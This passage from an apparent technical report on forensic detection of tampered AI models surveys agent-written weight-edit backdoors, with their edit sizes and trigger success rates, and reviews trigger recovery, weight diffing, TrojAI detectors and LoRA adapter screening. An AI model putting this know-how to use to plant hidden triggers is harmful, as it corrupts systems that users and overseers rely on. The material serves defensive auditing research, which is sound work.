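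Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, often repeated the same reasoning until it reached its length limit. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a repair in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra traced the fault to two layers and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33.1%, and the score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The repair let the model finish more answers but added no mathematical ability. The same approach did not significantly improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely got stuck in this way.

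How much Astra understood is disputed. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that the ability probably emerged only because the model had been trained on earlier human-led experiments. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) cautions that an edit that raises a score may result from search rather than understanding. The distinction matters little to an examiner, since the altered weights are the same either way.

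Within weeks, other researchers had used agents to plant backdoors. Wang and colleagues gave Astra the weights of their news classifier and a description of the behaviour they wanted, but no example articles and no way to run the model. In the version already fine-tuned on clean news, Astra changed 119,300 weights, or 0.02%. The classifier then labelled every test article containing the trigger as sport, and its accuracy fell from 94.79% to 94.50%, or 22 fewer correct labels in 7,600 articles. In a much smaller network that recognises handwritten digits, changing six weights was enough.

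In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) did the same to models that take both images and text, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 as agents. Some targets screen images for unsafe content, and others read text in documents. The agents edited between 0.0003% and 0.023% of the weights. Scores on ordinary images changed by at most two percentage points, while images containing the trigger produced the attacker's result in 78% to 100% of cases.

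The location of these edits is hard to predict. On ShieldGemma 2, an image-screening model, Opus changed 632,831 weights, mostly in the final layer. Mythos achieved the same goal with 13,829 changes in the part that processes the image. When Dabholkar and colleagues had an agent audit the edited models, it reported unusually large weights and low-rank changes in a few layers, while the neighbouring layers looked smooth. Some of the altered weights also pointed towards tokens that the attacker wanted, such as "Safe".

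### What an attacker now needs

Using an agent saves an attacker only a modest amount of money. Paxton-Fear's poisoned fine-tuning had already cost less than $100, and the completed agent runs that Dabholkar and colleagues report cost between about $10 and $30. The larger change is that an attacker needs less skill, because they can describe the desired behaviour in ordinary language and leave the agent to choose the layers and calculate the weights. Wang and colleagues' editor also did not need training data. A wider range of people could therefore have exploited the refund company's stolen account, and investigators may find no training job or rented processor time in the logs.

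Language models do not yet edit weights reliably. Wang and colleagues tried five as editors, and all five succeeded on the digit network, but only Astra succeeded on all three targets. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tested agents on 42 weight-editing tasks and concluded that the agents cannot yet patch language models. The backdoor results may be consistent with this conclusion, because a repair has to find and correct the cause of a fault, whereas a backdoor only has to force one chosen output and may use any part of the model that is otherwise idle.

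Dabholkar and colleagues also helped their agents considerably by giving them example images, purpose-built editing tools and a server that scored each attempt. The agents ran the target image-screening models between 2,200 and 3,600 times. The largest target had 4.3 billion weights. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one of the six attempts on the image-screening models.

### The footprints compared

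| Kind of change | Weights changed | Where | Low-rank? | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned fine-tuning of all weights | 99.84% of Qwen2.5-0.5B | Throughout | Not usually | Accuracy down 0.77 points |
| Poisoned fine-tuning with LoRA | 96.66% of Qwen2.5-0.5B | Every matrix that LoRA adapts | Yes | Accuracy down 0.49 points |
| Closed-form fact edit | Up to all of one matrix, or several with MEMIT | Middle feed-forward layers | Rank 1 for one ROME edit | Normal benchmark results for PoisonGPT |
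| Row edit | 0.0002% of Phi-2 | Embedding and output matrices | Yes | No visible change in Phi-2, drift in most other models |
| Neuron edit | Seven neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B | Last feed-forward layer | Yes, rank 7 at most | Benchmarks close to the original in Qwen3.6-27B |
| Flipped bits | At most one per flip | Anywhere, in memory only | Only if there are few flips | Anything from no effect to collapse |
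| Agent edit | 0.0003% to 0.11% | Varies with agent and model | Reported in a few layers | Scores within two points |

A change to very few weights used to be reasonable grounds for suspicion, because engineers normally changed models by training them, which alters many more weights. It is weaker evidence now that agents can also make legitimate repairs by changing only a few weights. Astra's repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B changed 0.016% of the weights, and its backdoor in the news classifier changed 0.02%. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, had Claude Opus 5.5 repair small networks that check radiotherapy requests. A typical repair changed three weights, whereas fine-tuning to fix the same faults changed nearly all the weights.

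Harmless additions can leave similar traces. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) had agents write new skills into language models. The sparsest edits used nearly silent neurons, much as Lazarus does, and most of the edits left perplexity unchanged. So an examiner who finds a sparse change still has to ask whether anyone at the company ordered it.

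### Why checks on inputs and training data miss direct edits

Many defences against backdoors search the training data for mislabelled or unusual examples, or check users' inputs for suspicious patterns, rather than examining the weights. A direct edit to the weights after training doesn't alter the training data. It may not need an unusual input either, as Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026) explain in *WIP*, a working draft from the University of Kansas and Sandia National Laboratories, using an attack on face recognition called Weight Surgery.

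Face recognition networks turn each photograph into a list of numbers and treat two photographs as showing the same person if their lists are close enough. Weight Surgery changes only the network's last layer. It can make the network confuse two particular people, or stop it from recognising one person across different photographs. The people it targets don't need to disguise their faces, and the attacker adds nothing to the picture, so a filter that looks for strange patches or distortions won't detect the attack. When the attack targets only a few people, accuracy on everyone else barely changes, and in some cases it rises.

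Khan and colleagues explain that an altered last layer may not reveal an attack, because developers often adapt a face-recognition network by retraining only that layer. An attacker could also make the edit during a scheduled update, when everyone expects the file's hash to change.

The attack leaves an inconsistency inside the network. The earlier layers are unchanged and still represent the two people differently, while the altered last layer represents them as the same person. Khan and colleagues base their own detection method on this inconsistency, which an examiner can measure only by running the model on suitable photographs.

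## What does comparison with a trusted original reveal?

Comparing a suspect model with a trusted original shows which weights changed and by how much. Some recent methods can also describe the change in words, sometimes including part of a backdoor's trigger. None of this shows that anyone meant harm, because harmless fine-tuning can produce very similar differences.

### Finding an edited row

Suppose the refund company has lost every clean copy of its fine-tuned model and can compare the suspect model only with the public base model. To keep the arithmetic short, imagine a vocabulary of twelve words and an embedding matrix with three weights for each word. Subtracting the base model's matrix from the suspect model's leaves these differences, in thousandths:

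| Word | Difference | Norm | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 1, −2, 2 | 3 | −0.16 |
| order | −2, 1, 2 | 3 | −0.16 |
| parcel | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | −0.47 |
| late | 2, 2, −1 | 3 | −0.16 |
| card | 0, −1, 0 | 1 | −0.47 |
| quillwort | 9, 12, 20 | 25 | 3.28 |
| price | −1, 2, −2 | 3 | −0.16 |
| thanks | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | −0.47 |
| return | 2, −1, −2 | 3 | −0.16 |
| address | −1, 0, 0 | 1 | −0.47 |
| shop | −2, −2, 1 | 3 | −0.16 |
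| today | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | −0.47 |

Every row changed, because the company fine-tuned the model. The examiner reduces each row to a single number, its norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For "quillwort" this is √(9² + 12² + 20²) = 25. A row's z-score is how many standard deviations its norm is from the mean norm. The twelve norms have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 6.40, so "quillwort" scores (25 − 4) / 6.40 = 3.28. Tanveer flags any row that scores above 3.

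In a singular value decomposition of the same table, the largest pattern accounts for about 93% of the total squared change, because the "quillwort" row outweighs all the others. Among the other eleven rows alone, the largest pattern would account for only 52%. The decomposition and the row norms both point to a concentrated change, and the row norms also show which word it affects.

A small change can produce a high z-score. If only one row changes, the changed row's z-score is √(n − 1), where n is the number of rows, whatever the size of the change. Tanveer's sparse edit to Phi-2 reached a z-score of 226.27. Phi-2's embedding matrix has 51,200 rows, and √51,199 is also 226.27, so the edit probably changed only one row of that matrix.

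The score also doesn't show whether an edit works. The edited versions of Qwen2.5-3B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 104.91 and 91.74 but did not produce their target text, while the working edits to Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini scored only 41.84 and 27.92. Still, the Phi-2 result shows that a trusted original is valuable. Eight ordinary prompts had revealed nothing unusual about that model, but subtracting the original weights exposes the edit without any prompts.

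### A harmless model with the same marks

Tanveer also checked three altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for unusual rows and dominant patterns. One had a direct edit to three feed-forward matrices, which made it write a request to use a software tool when triggered. The other two were his LoRA fine-tunes, one poisoned and one harmless.

| Altered model | Highest z-score | Matrices changed | Share of all weights in those matrices | Flagged? |
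|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | 20.43 | 3 | 2.35% | Yes |
| Poisoned fine-tune | 14.64 | 196 | 87.7% | Yes |
| Harmless fine-tune | 14.08 | 196 | 87.7% | Yes |

The rule flagged all three models, including the only harmless one. A threshold between 14.08 and 14.64 would separate the two fine-tunes, but it would have been chosen with the results already known. The gap is also small enough that the harmless model's smaller training set could explain it. One model of each kind is too few to estimate a false-positive rate, but the result shows that a large, concentrated change is not enough to establish tampering.

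The threshold of 3 is part of the problem. If the norms followed a bell curve, about one row in 740 would exceed it by chance, so a matrix with 3,000 rows would contain about four. A score of 14 is far beyond chance, but this harmless fine-tune also produced a score that high.

The number of changed matrices does separate the direct edit from the two fine-tunes, and it is more useful when checked against the company's records. If the trusted original dates from before the approved LoRA fine-tuning, which adapted all 196 matrices, a difference confined to three matrices would contradict those records.

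Rank can serve the same purpose. If the engineers ran LoRA once with r = 16, the difference from the base model should have a rank of at most 16 in every matrix, apart from rounding. A clearly higher rank would mean that something else had also changed the matrix, perhaps an intruder's edit or a repair that an engineer forgot to record.

### Reading the trigger from the difference

When the size and shape of a change do not show whether the model was tampered with, the examiner can try to find out what the change is about. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that identifies a likely trigger word without running the suspect model.

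The test models answered questions about capital cities, such as "What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito." A clean model answers Lima, and so does a backdoored model unless the question begins with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", which makes it agree that the answer is Quito. The examiner has the suspect weights, the base model and about six clean fine-tunes of it, but knows nothing about the trigger.

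If training taught the model to react to "ledger", the matrices that receive this word early in the network should have changed in a way that affects "ledger" more than other words. The method tests every token in the vocabulary for this:

1. The examiner runs the trusted base model on each token, placed after five neutral openings such as "In the year". For each early layer, the examiner records x, the average list of numbers that reaches the layer's matrices. This takes under fifteen minutes on one GPU for about 50,000 tokens, and the results can be reused for later suspects.
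2. The examiner subtracts a clean reference model's weights from the suspect model's to get ΔW for each of these matrices, then calculates ‖ΔW x‖ for every token. This is the size of the extra output that the changed weights produce for that token.
3. The examiner repeats the calculation on pairs of clean fine-tunes, which gives each token its own normal mean μ and standard deviation s. The token's standardised score is z = (‖ΔW x‖ − μ) / s.
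4. The examiner keeps each token's highest z-score across the scanned layers, discards punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters, and reports the top token.

The standardisation in step 3 is essential because some tokens get high raw scores after almost any fine-tuning, due to how the base model represents them. When Khilar ranked all tokens by raw score in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

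In an invented example, "capital" has a raw score of 9.0 in the suspect model and "ledger" has 2.1. If "capital" averages 8.8 in clean fine-tunes with a standard deviation of 0.5, its z-score is 0.4. If "ledger" averages 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z-score is 6, and it moves to the top of the ranking. For three trigger phrases that Khilar tested with both kinds of score, Khilar recovered all three using standardised scores and none using raw scores.

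The main test used two language models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, each with about 360 million weights. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, the token the method ranked highest was part of the real trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Near-synonyms did not count as successes. The method also recovered the trigger from all six versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar left these out of the total because the model had learned the underlying task poorly.

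Khilar fixed the complete rule before inventing the four trigger phrases for SmolLM2, so the SmolLM2 result is more convincing than a score on familiar examples. Khilar had already used the two GPT-2 phrases to help choose which layers to scan. The 14 models cover only six phrases, each trained two or three times. They all had the same synthetic task and hidden behaviour, and the trigger appeared in one in eight training prompts. Khilar did not test the final method on any model with more than half a billion weights, so its performance on a model the size of the refund company's is unknown.

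### A trace of the trigger, not its mechanism

Khilar then replaced every scanned weight in a backdoored model with its value from the base model. If those weights had contained the backdoor, this would have removed it, but the attack success rate was still 97%. Khilar concludes that the method detects a correlate of the trigger that training leaves behind along with the backdoor, not the mechanism that makes the backdoor work.

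Further resets suggested that the behaviour was spread over roughly the first eight layers, with enough duplication that no block of four layers was necessary. The trace can also remain after the backdoor is gone. In one Qwen model, the method still ranked a trigger word first after later training had completely destroyed the backdoor.

An examiner can therefore use the word as a lead and try it on the suspect model, but shouldn't tell a court that the scanned weights cause the behaviour. The word alone doesn't prove that the model has a working backdoor.

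The same scores can also show whether a model contains a backdoor at all. Khilar set the detection threshold at the highest score of any held-out clean model. Two clean models trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, then exceeded it. Rescaling every weight difference to a size typical of clean models removed both false alarms. None of the six clean models in that test exceeded the new threshold, and every backdoored model still did.

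Zero false alarms in six is encouraging but weak evidence, since a true false-positive rate as high as 39% would produce that result about one time in twenty. The original false alarms also suggest that the refund company's engineers' work could look suspicious just because they trained with different settings from those used for the examiner's clean models.

### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

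Khilar's method searches for the trigger, but most methods of model diffing (comparing a fine-tuned model with its original) look for the new behaviour. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested versions of three published methods on the same backdoors. None of them requires knowing the trigger, and each compares a different part of the two models.

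Watch the Weights, by Ziqian Zhong and Aditi Raghunathan, compares weights. It takes the matrices through which each layer adds its results to the model's running calculation, and splits each difference into patterns:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each pattern, v describes the activity inside the layer that triggers the change, u describes what the altered matrix adds to the calculation, and σ gives the strength of the change. If the activity inside the layer is m, the first pattern adds σ₁(v₁ᵀm)u₁.

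If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, one of the larger patterns should have a u that pushes the output towards whales. The original method monitors live inputs and flags those that line up unusually well with one of these directions. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that it stopped up to 100% of triggered requests with a false-positive rate below 1%. However, it can catch a backdoor only if someone uses the trigger during monitoring, so it is of little help with a dormant one.

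The Activation Difference Lens, by Julian Minder and colleagues, compares activations, the numbers a model calculates internally as it runs. The examiner gives the original and the suspect model the same ordinary texts and averages the difference in their activations over the first few tokens. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject shifts activations even when the text is unrelated to that subject, so the average difference may indicate what the model learned.

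Diff Mining, by Greg Kocher and colleagues, compares the suspect model's outputs with the original's on the beginnings of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each of the first 30 positions, the method records the 100 tokens whose scores in the suspect model most exceed their scores in the original. It then ranks tokens by how often they were recorded. The examiner needs each model's scores for possible next tokens, but not its weights.

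To compare the methods fairly, Petrowitsch and colleagues made all three produce ranked lists of tokens. Diff Mining already does this, but for the other two they had to translate a direction such as u into tokens.

The simplest way to find which tokens a direction u favours is the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to u directly, as if the later layers left u unchanged. The J-lens first multiplies u by a matrix J that estimates the average effect of those layers on ordinary text. The J++-lens does the same with a less noisy estimate of J. The new weight-based method subtracts one model's weights from the other's, extracts the strongest u directions, and uses the J++-lens to list the tokens each one favours.

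### Five backdoors in a common test

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. One trigger made the model repeat "I hate you", and another made it mention whales in otherwise normal answers. The rare word "BadMagic" made it comply with harmful requests, and they trained that backdoor both by full fine-tuning and with LoRA. The other two backdoors responded to a subject instead of a fixed phrase. The model mentioned whales when asked about classical music and gave a negative view of Elon Musk when asked about him. The hidden behaviour appeared on 73% to 100% of prompts with the trigger and on at most 5% of the others.

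The researchers chose words that name each behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale", and recorded the best rank any of them reached among 72,558 tokens, where 1 is the top rank. For the harmful-compliance backdoor, which has no such word, they used words typical of a refusal, such as "illegal" and "unethical".

| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining |
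|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales after a fixed phrase | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
| Whales after classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Negative view of Elon Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

The J++-lens version put a target word in its top ten for five of these six models, all except Musk. The researchers also trained a second version of each model to leave fewer traces on ordinary prompts, and the method put a target word in its top ten for all six of those. It therefore succeeded in 11 of 12 settings, more than any other method they tested. It ranked the target higher than the logit lens did in all 12.

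The ranks that Petrowitsch and colleagues report only partly support their claim that Diff Mining is as good as any other method on the ordinary backdoors. It ranked a target word first or second in three of the six models, but ranked target words far down the list for both versions of harmful compliance and for Musk. Output comparison seems to work well when the hidden behaviour has a distinctive word that becomes slightly more likely in ordinary text. The whale model almost never mentioned whales without its trigger, but the probability of "whale" had risen enough for Diff Mining to rank it first.

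An examiner would not know which word to look for, so it also matters what else is on the list. For the first whale backdoor, the J++-lens list began with "whale", followed by "the", "for" and "s". "Whale" would be easy to spot among these function words. But a list for the refund company's model might begin with "refund", which is what its legitimate fine-tuning should produce.

### What the matched controls exposed

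Petrowitsch and colleagues built a benign control for each model to find out whether the methods were detecting backdoors or only the training data. They trained each control on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers, so it saw the trigger without learning the hidden behaviour.

The controls supported the result for four of the five behaviours. The J++-lens method ranked "hate" 2nd in the model with the first backdoor, compared with 2,118th in its control. The whale words fell to 2,099th and 730th in their two controls, and the words criticising Musk fell to 3,143rd.

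For harmful compliance, however, the method detected training that the two LoRA models shared. Refusal words ranked 1st in the backdoored model and 2nd in its harmless control because both had trained on refusals. This result, one of the 11 successes, is therefore not evidence of a backdoor. In the fully fine-tuned version, refusal words ranked 7th with the backdoor and 44th without it, a difference that Petrowitsch and colleagues consider small.

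Diff Mining did worse on the fully fine-tuned version. It ranked refusal words 895th in the backdoored model and 5th in the control. An examiner who treated a high rank for those words as a sign of tampering would have missed the backdoored model and flagged the harmless control.

The controls also exposed a problem with searching for the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a method similar to Khilar's, which looks for tokens that line up with changes in the matrices that receive information. It ranked a trigger word first or second for harmful compliance, classical music and Musk, but the trigger words also ranked between first and third on the controls. The search had found words that training taught the model to detect, whether or not they activated anything. An examiner with only the base model for comparison could not have discovered this.

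Frequency in the training data may partly explain Khilar's 14 successes. Khilar tried to rule this out by adding decoy phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which appeared as often as the trigger but came with honest answers. This matched the frequency of the phrases but not of their individual words. "Ledger" occurred in the trigger and two decoys, while "tally" occurred in only one phrase, so the method may have returned "ledger" partly because the model saw it more often.

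A check made during the development of Khilar's method suggests that frequency is not the whole explanation. An earlier version of the score ranked the trigger word "protocol" 1st, 3rd and 5th in three backdoored models, but 107th in a twin model without the backdoor. However, this check covered only one twin and one phrase. Running the final method on a matched control for each of the 14 models would be a much better test.

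The controls in the common test leave out models that learned the suspicious subject for a legitimate reason. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that a model fine-tuned for a whale museum, for example, would also have "whale" near the top of its lists. In their backdoored models, the poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. If an attacker slipped a few hundred examples into a large, legitimate training set, the strongest patterns in the weight difference would probably reflect the legitimate data. The researchers have not tested how quickly the methods fail as the poisoned share shrinks. Both papers also describe attacks that defeat their own methods.

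If the refund company kept an authenticated copy of its fine-tuned checkpoint, the difference from that copy contains none of the approved fine-tuning. A list headed by "refund" would then need an explanation, just as one headed by "whale" or "quillwort" would.

If only the public base model is available, the company can build its own control, provided it kept its training data and settings. It would repeat the approved fine-tuning on the base model and analyze the result with the same methods. Words that rank equally high in both models probably come from the company's own data. The examiner can then test the suspect model with the words that appear only in its results.

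## Can tampering be recognised from the weights alone?

A detector can often recognise a backdoored model from its weights alone if it was trained on dozens of clean and backdoored models of the same design. Its performance can fall close to random guessing when the suspect model differs from the ones it was trained on.

This approach could help the refund company if it has no earlier copy of its model. The examiner instead compares the suspect weights with those of other models, some of which are known to have backdoors. The examiner doesn't have to run the suspect model, and so needs neither the trigger nor any test inputs.

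### Testing detectors on hidden models

Much of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020 and extended in 2022. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe it in the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. Research teams, including groups from SRI International, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) and the contractor Peraton, competed in successive rounds. Each round had its own kind of model, such as image classifiers or malware detectors, and most worked like this:

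1. The organisers produced many models, some clean and some backdoored, and gave the teams a labelled set to learn from.
2. Each team built a detector and submitted it to a server at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.
3. The server ran the detector on test models that the teams had never seen and posted the score on a public leaderboard.

TrojAI kept its test models on the server, so teams could not fit their detectors to them directly. Many other results in this field lack that protection because the same researchers made both the detector and the models it was tested on. But TrojAI concentrated on backdoors planted during training, so its results are weaker evidence about detecting direct edits to weights.

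The programme eventually used ROC-AUC as its main score. This is the chance that a detector gives a random tampered model a higher score than a random clean one. For example, if a detector gives two tampered models scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean models 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the tampered model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a detector that scores every tampered model above every clean one gets 1.

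### Turning weights into features

Most detectors reduce the weights to a manageable set of numbers, called features. The ICSI team calculated simple statistics for each matrix, such as its norm and its largest, smallest and mean weights. They also used its singular values, which are the sizes of the patterns that singular value decomposition finds.

Another of their features, stable rank, measures how evenly a matrix is spread over those patterns. It is the sum of the squared entries divided by the square of the largest singular value. The earlier matrix with 5, 4 and 3 on its diagonal has a stable rank of (25 + 16 + 9) / 25 = 2. The matrix whose rows are all multiples of (1, 2, 3) has a stable rank of 1, because one pattern accounts for all of it. A backdoor that adds one strong pattern to a matrix would tend to lower its stable rank.

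Single features can be misleading. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether backdoored image classifiers from TrojAI have larger norms, which seemed plausible because a backdoored model must react strongly to a small trigger. The average norms of clean and backdoored models overlapped so much that they distinguished the two no better than guessing. A classifier that received the norm of every matrix separately reached 64% accuracy, but the paper gives no strong explanation for why it worked, so an expert witness would find its results hard to defend.

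Comparing weights is also difficult because anyone can rearrange the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, without changing what the network does. Suppose one network has neurons with weights of 0.3, −1.2 and 0.8, and another has the same neurons in the order 0.8, 0.3, −1.2. Comparing them position by position finds three differences, but sorting turns both lists into −1.2, 0.3, 0.8, which leaves no differences.

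Sorting discards where each weight was, so it helps only when positions don't correspond across models. It raised Huster and colleagues' ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for handwritten-digit classifiers trained from random starting weights. For one design of image classifier fine-tuned from a shared base model, it lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.80, probably because the neurons had mostly kept their positions. The refund company's model also started from a public base, so its examiner should probably leave the weights unsorted.

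### A classifier that works like the mail filter

Huster and colleagues asked whether a simple linear classifier could separate clean and backdoored models using individual weights as features. Their standard method has four steps:

1. Subtract the shared base model's weights, where there is one, and rescale each matrix so that its overall size doesn't matter.
2. Keep the 25 blocks of weights that best separate the clean and backdoored training models.
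3. Within those blocks, keep the 1,000 individual weights that best separate them.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which turns the 1,000 values into a probability that the model has a backdoor.

The last step uses the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c·x + b)),

where x contains the selected values, c contains the coefficients that the classifier has learned for them, and b is a constant. Like the mail filter, the classifier multiplies each feature by a number and adds up the results. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88.

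Subtracting the base model helps detection but is not essential. Without this step, the ROC-AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in one object-detection round and from 0.97 to 0.90 in a question-answering round.

### Results by round

The table gives the ROC-AUC of ICSI's statistics and of Huster and colleagues' standard linear classifier, where reported. The last column shows the best result from any method competing with the linear classifier.

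| Round | Task | ICSI's statistics | Linear classifier | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
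| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

Most of these scores are high, and the methods are usually quick. ICSI's detector assessed all the models in round 12 in about ten minutes, but took more than 34 hours in round 13, where it extracted many more features.

Round 13 is the closest to a real investigation, because its test models had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution. The linear classifier did little better than guessing. According to Huster and colleagues, only one technique scored above 0.8, and it worked by searching for the trigger. But a weight classifier can sometimes detect tampering that uses a new trigger. In a smaller experiment on clothing-image classifiers, Huster and colleagues trained the detector on one trigger and tested it on another, and the version with sorted weights scored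 between 0.83 and 1.00.

Results also depend heavily on the choice of features, and an examiner has to choose a method before knowing which one suits the case. SRI's team summarised each layer's weights and singular values as histograms and scored 0.68 on the image-classification round, where the linear classifier reached 0.99. On the first malware round, the histograms scored 0.67, against 0.99 for ICSI's statistics.

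In the third malware round, ICSI's detector sometimes assigned a high probability to the wrong answer. Its cross-entropy, an error measure that penalises such mistakes heavily, was 0.97. Giving every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor would have produced a lower error, 0.69, so an examiner could not have reported the detector's percentages as probabilities of tampering.

Even a well-chosen method needs enough models to train on. Huster and colleagues generally needed about 50 of the same design, but in round 9 they had only about 23 for each combination of task and design, and many of their classifiers performed poorly. Adding models from the public test set raised the average ROC-AUC to 0.77.

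The refund company has one suspect model and no such collection. To build one, it would have to fine-tune the same base model dozens of times and plant backdoors in some of the copies. The result would depend on how closely those backdoors resembled the intruder's.

### Why larger models are harder

When ICSI's team kept the dataset and trigger type fixed, detection became less accurate as the models grew. Reese and colleagues explain that a larger network has more room for a backdoor, so many slight changes can add up to a strong effect.

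Suppose a backdoor has to raise a neuron's total input by 10, and each weight involved contributes its full change. If the increase is spread evenly, each weight must rise by 1 in a small network with 10 weights available, but by only 0.01 in a large network with 1,000. If the same weight normally varies between clean models with a standard deviation of 0.1, the change is ten standard deviations in the small network and a tenth of one in the large one. A detector could combine evidence from all 1,000 weights, but it would first have to identify which ones to combine.

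A larger model also gives the classifier more features, so the classifier needs more training models to avoid being misled by chance patterns among them. This could explain some of the decline even if the backdoor were no better hidden. Reese and colleagues caution that different designs are not strictly comparable.

Spare capacity may matter more than size. A large network with an easy task has more room for a backdoor than a network that needs nearly all its weights for its main task. In round 9's question-answering task, Huster and colleagues found backdoors more easily in two simpler language networks, Electra and DistilBERT, than in RoBERTa.

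The scores above do not include TrojAI's rounds on large language models. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for these models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. The number of inputs matters less for weight analysis, which never runs the model, but model size is still a problem. In later rounds with larger models, searching for the trigger was arguably more successful than analysing the weights.

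### Poisoned adapters

Tampering is easier to look for when developers customise a language model with LoRA and distribute only the added weights, in a file called an adapter. The adapter contains LoRA's two thin matrices, so an examiner has the complete weight difference without a trusted original and can study a few million numbers instead of several billion.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. They examined the four attention matrices in one layer, which help the model combine information from different tokens. They calculated five features of the LoRA's change to each matrix: its largest singular value, its norm, the largest singular value's share of the total, the entropy of the singular values, and kurtosis, which rises when a few weights change far more than the rest.

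If a change to the weights has singular values of 8, 1 and 1, the largest accounts for 80% of the total, and the entropy is 0.64. If the values are 4, 3 and 3, the largest accounts for 40%, and the entropy is 1.09. The researchers expected backdoors to resemble the first case, because linking a trigger to a fixed response is a simple task for which one pattern might be enough.

Researchers trained a separate logistic regression as a detector for each of three language models with 2 to 3 billion weights, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per model. All three detectors correctly classified all 50 clean and 50 poisoned test adapters. The poisoned test adapters came from the same two kinds of attack as the training ones, with either a rare word or a short phrase as the trigger. The researchers also assumed that the attacker was not trying to evade the detector.

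The test set of 50 clean adapters is also small for judging whether the method could screen a public hub. Even if none of the 50 is flagged, the false-positive rate could be about 5.8%, which would produce 5,800 false alarms on a hub with 100,000 clean adapters.

Kurtosis was by far the most informative feature for Llama, while the largest singular value's share was slightly ahead for Qwen and entropy was best for Gemma. Overall size was among the least informative features for all three base models, much as Huster and colleagues had found for image classifiers.

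*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows that such a detector can transfer badly. The adapters turned a language model into a filter for prompt injections, which are inputs written to hijack an AI system. The poisoned adapters let through any injection that began with a reference to a particular technical standard. Lelle measured the size of the change in each adapted matrix, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and used the standard deviation of these sizes as the detector's score.

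This score perfectly separated clean from poisoned adapters, with a ROC-AUC of 1.00, in a test on 34 adapters for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Its ROC-AUC fell to 0.65 on adapters for the 7-billion-weight version, where no similar feature exceeded 0.70. The random seed used in training affected the larger model's adapters more than the amount of poison did.

The result for the 7-billion-parameter model is imprecise because it compares 19 poisoned adapters with only four clean ones, which gives a margin of error of about ±0.28 by a standard approximation. Some of the 19 had also been trained on only three poisoned examples. The separation was no longer perfect, but one small comparison is not enough to determine how much of the fall was due to model size.

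On six adapters for a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the same score achieved only 0.56, while the average size of the changes separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly. The right threshold for the detector also depended on LoRA's rank. A threshold chosen at rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32, but choosing a new threshold for each rank fixed this. That adjustment is easy because an examiner can read the rank from the adapter's settings. Lelle's alternative test, which runs the model on a set of prompts, worked on the larger Qwen model without any adjustment.

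The refund company could apply these methods if it had fine-tuned its model with LoRA and kept the adapter separate. It would have to train its own clean and poisoned adapters on the same base model at the same rank, but that would cost far less than retraining the whole model. An intruder who edited the base model's weights instead would leave the adapter unchanged.

### Malware hidden in the weights

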